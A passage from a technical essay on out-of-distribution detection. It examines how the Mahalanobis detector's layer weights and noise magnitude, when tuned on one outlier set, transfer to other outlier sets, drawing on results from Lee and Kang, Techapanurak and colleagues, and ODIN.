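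Across 274 combinations of input type and network, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973. However, the formula describes a weighted sum with one shared covariance matrix, and applies to neural networks only by analogy. Calculating the angle also requires images from dataset $t$, so a user can't calculate it for an unknown future source. They can measure the angles among the outlier sets they already have, which would give some warning of poor transfer.

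### Consequences for the layer weights

Lee and Kang computed their summaries from the final features and the logits. They did not fit the 2018 detector's layer weights $\alpha$, so their results apply to those weights only by analogy.

The analogy favours the 2018 detector in one respect. Each layer's Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class without identifying that class, and the detector combines these scores with only a few weights, so one might expect a gap of a few points, as with the four summaries.

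But the layer scores do show at which layer an image is unusual, and that layer can differ between outlier sets in much the same way. Suppose a detector uses an early and a late layer whose scores are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. Noisy photographs score 3 below the ID average at the early layer and match it at the late layer. Images with bland textures score 1 above the ID average at the early layer and 2 below it at the late layer.

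Weights fitted on the noisy photographs would use only the early layer and rank the bland images as more familiar than ID images. Their AUROC on the bland images would be 24%, compared with 94% for weights fitted on the bland images. In the formula, the length is 2.24 and the cosine is −0.45. Equal weights, which require no outliers, would give 69%.

The losses that Techapanurak and colleagues measured suggest that such differences between outlier sets are common. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet lost 21 points, far more than the 2.52 points in Lee and Kang's experiment with four summaries. The comparison is rough because Techapanurak and colleagues tuned on a single outlier set, included random noise among the outliers, and tuned $\varepsilon$ at the same time. A better test would calculate each outlier set's displacement in the layer scores and measure the angles between these displacements, which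 would not require retraining the classifiers.

### Consequences for the noise magnitude

The noise magnitude is a single number, so its closest comparison is the constant that weights the variance of the class distances in MahaVar. Lee and Kang chose this constant on the outlier set that OpenOOD designates for validation, then compared the results with those from choosing it on the other sets. On ImageNet, the average AUROC was 89.40% with the designated set and 89.41% with the others. On CIFAR-100, it was 80.74% and 80.73%, respectively. They conclude that choosing one constant on a designated validation set is sound.

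The lack of a gap is slightly less reassuring than it looks because, for every test set except the designated one, the constant was chosen on other outliers in both conditions. It therefore mainly shows that the choice of unrelated outliers makes little difference. Choosing the constant separately on each test dataset did produce a gap, of 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100.

The constant also has little effect, since MahaVar does about as well as VarRatio, which has no constant. The noise magnitude can matter much more. The perturbation's large gain on SVHN with the CIFAR-10 ResNet seems to have depended on a step big enough for the SVHN images to overshoot the class means. A step chosen on another outlier set might be too small for that, or so large that ID images overshoot as well.

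ODIN is somewhat closer evidence because it also perturbs the input but has no layer weights. In most of Techapanurak and colleagues' experiments, its performance dropped less than the Mahalanobis detector's. This suggests that a step size transfers better than a set of layer weights, though ODIN also tunes a temperature and perturbs the image to raise a different score. To separate the effects of the two settings in the Mahalanobis detector, one could keep the layer weights equal, choose only $\varepsilon$ on one outlier set, and test on the others.
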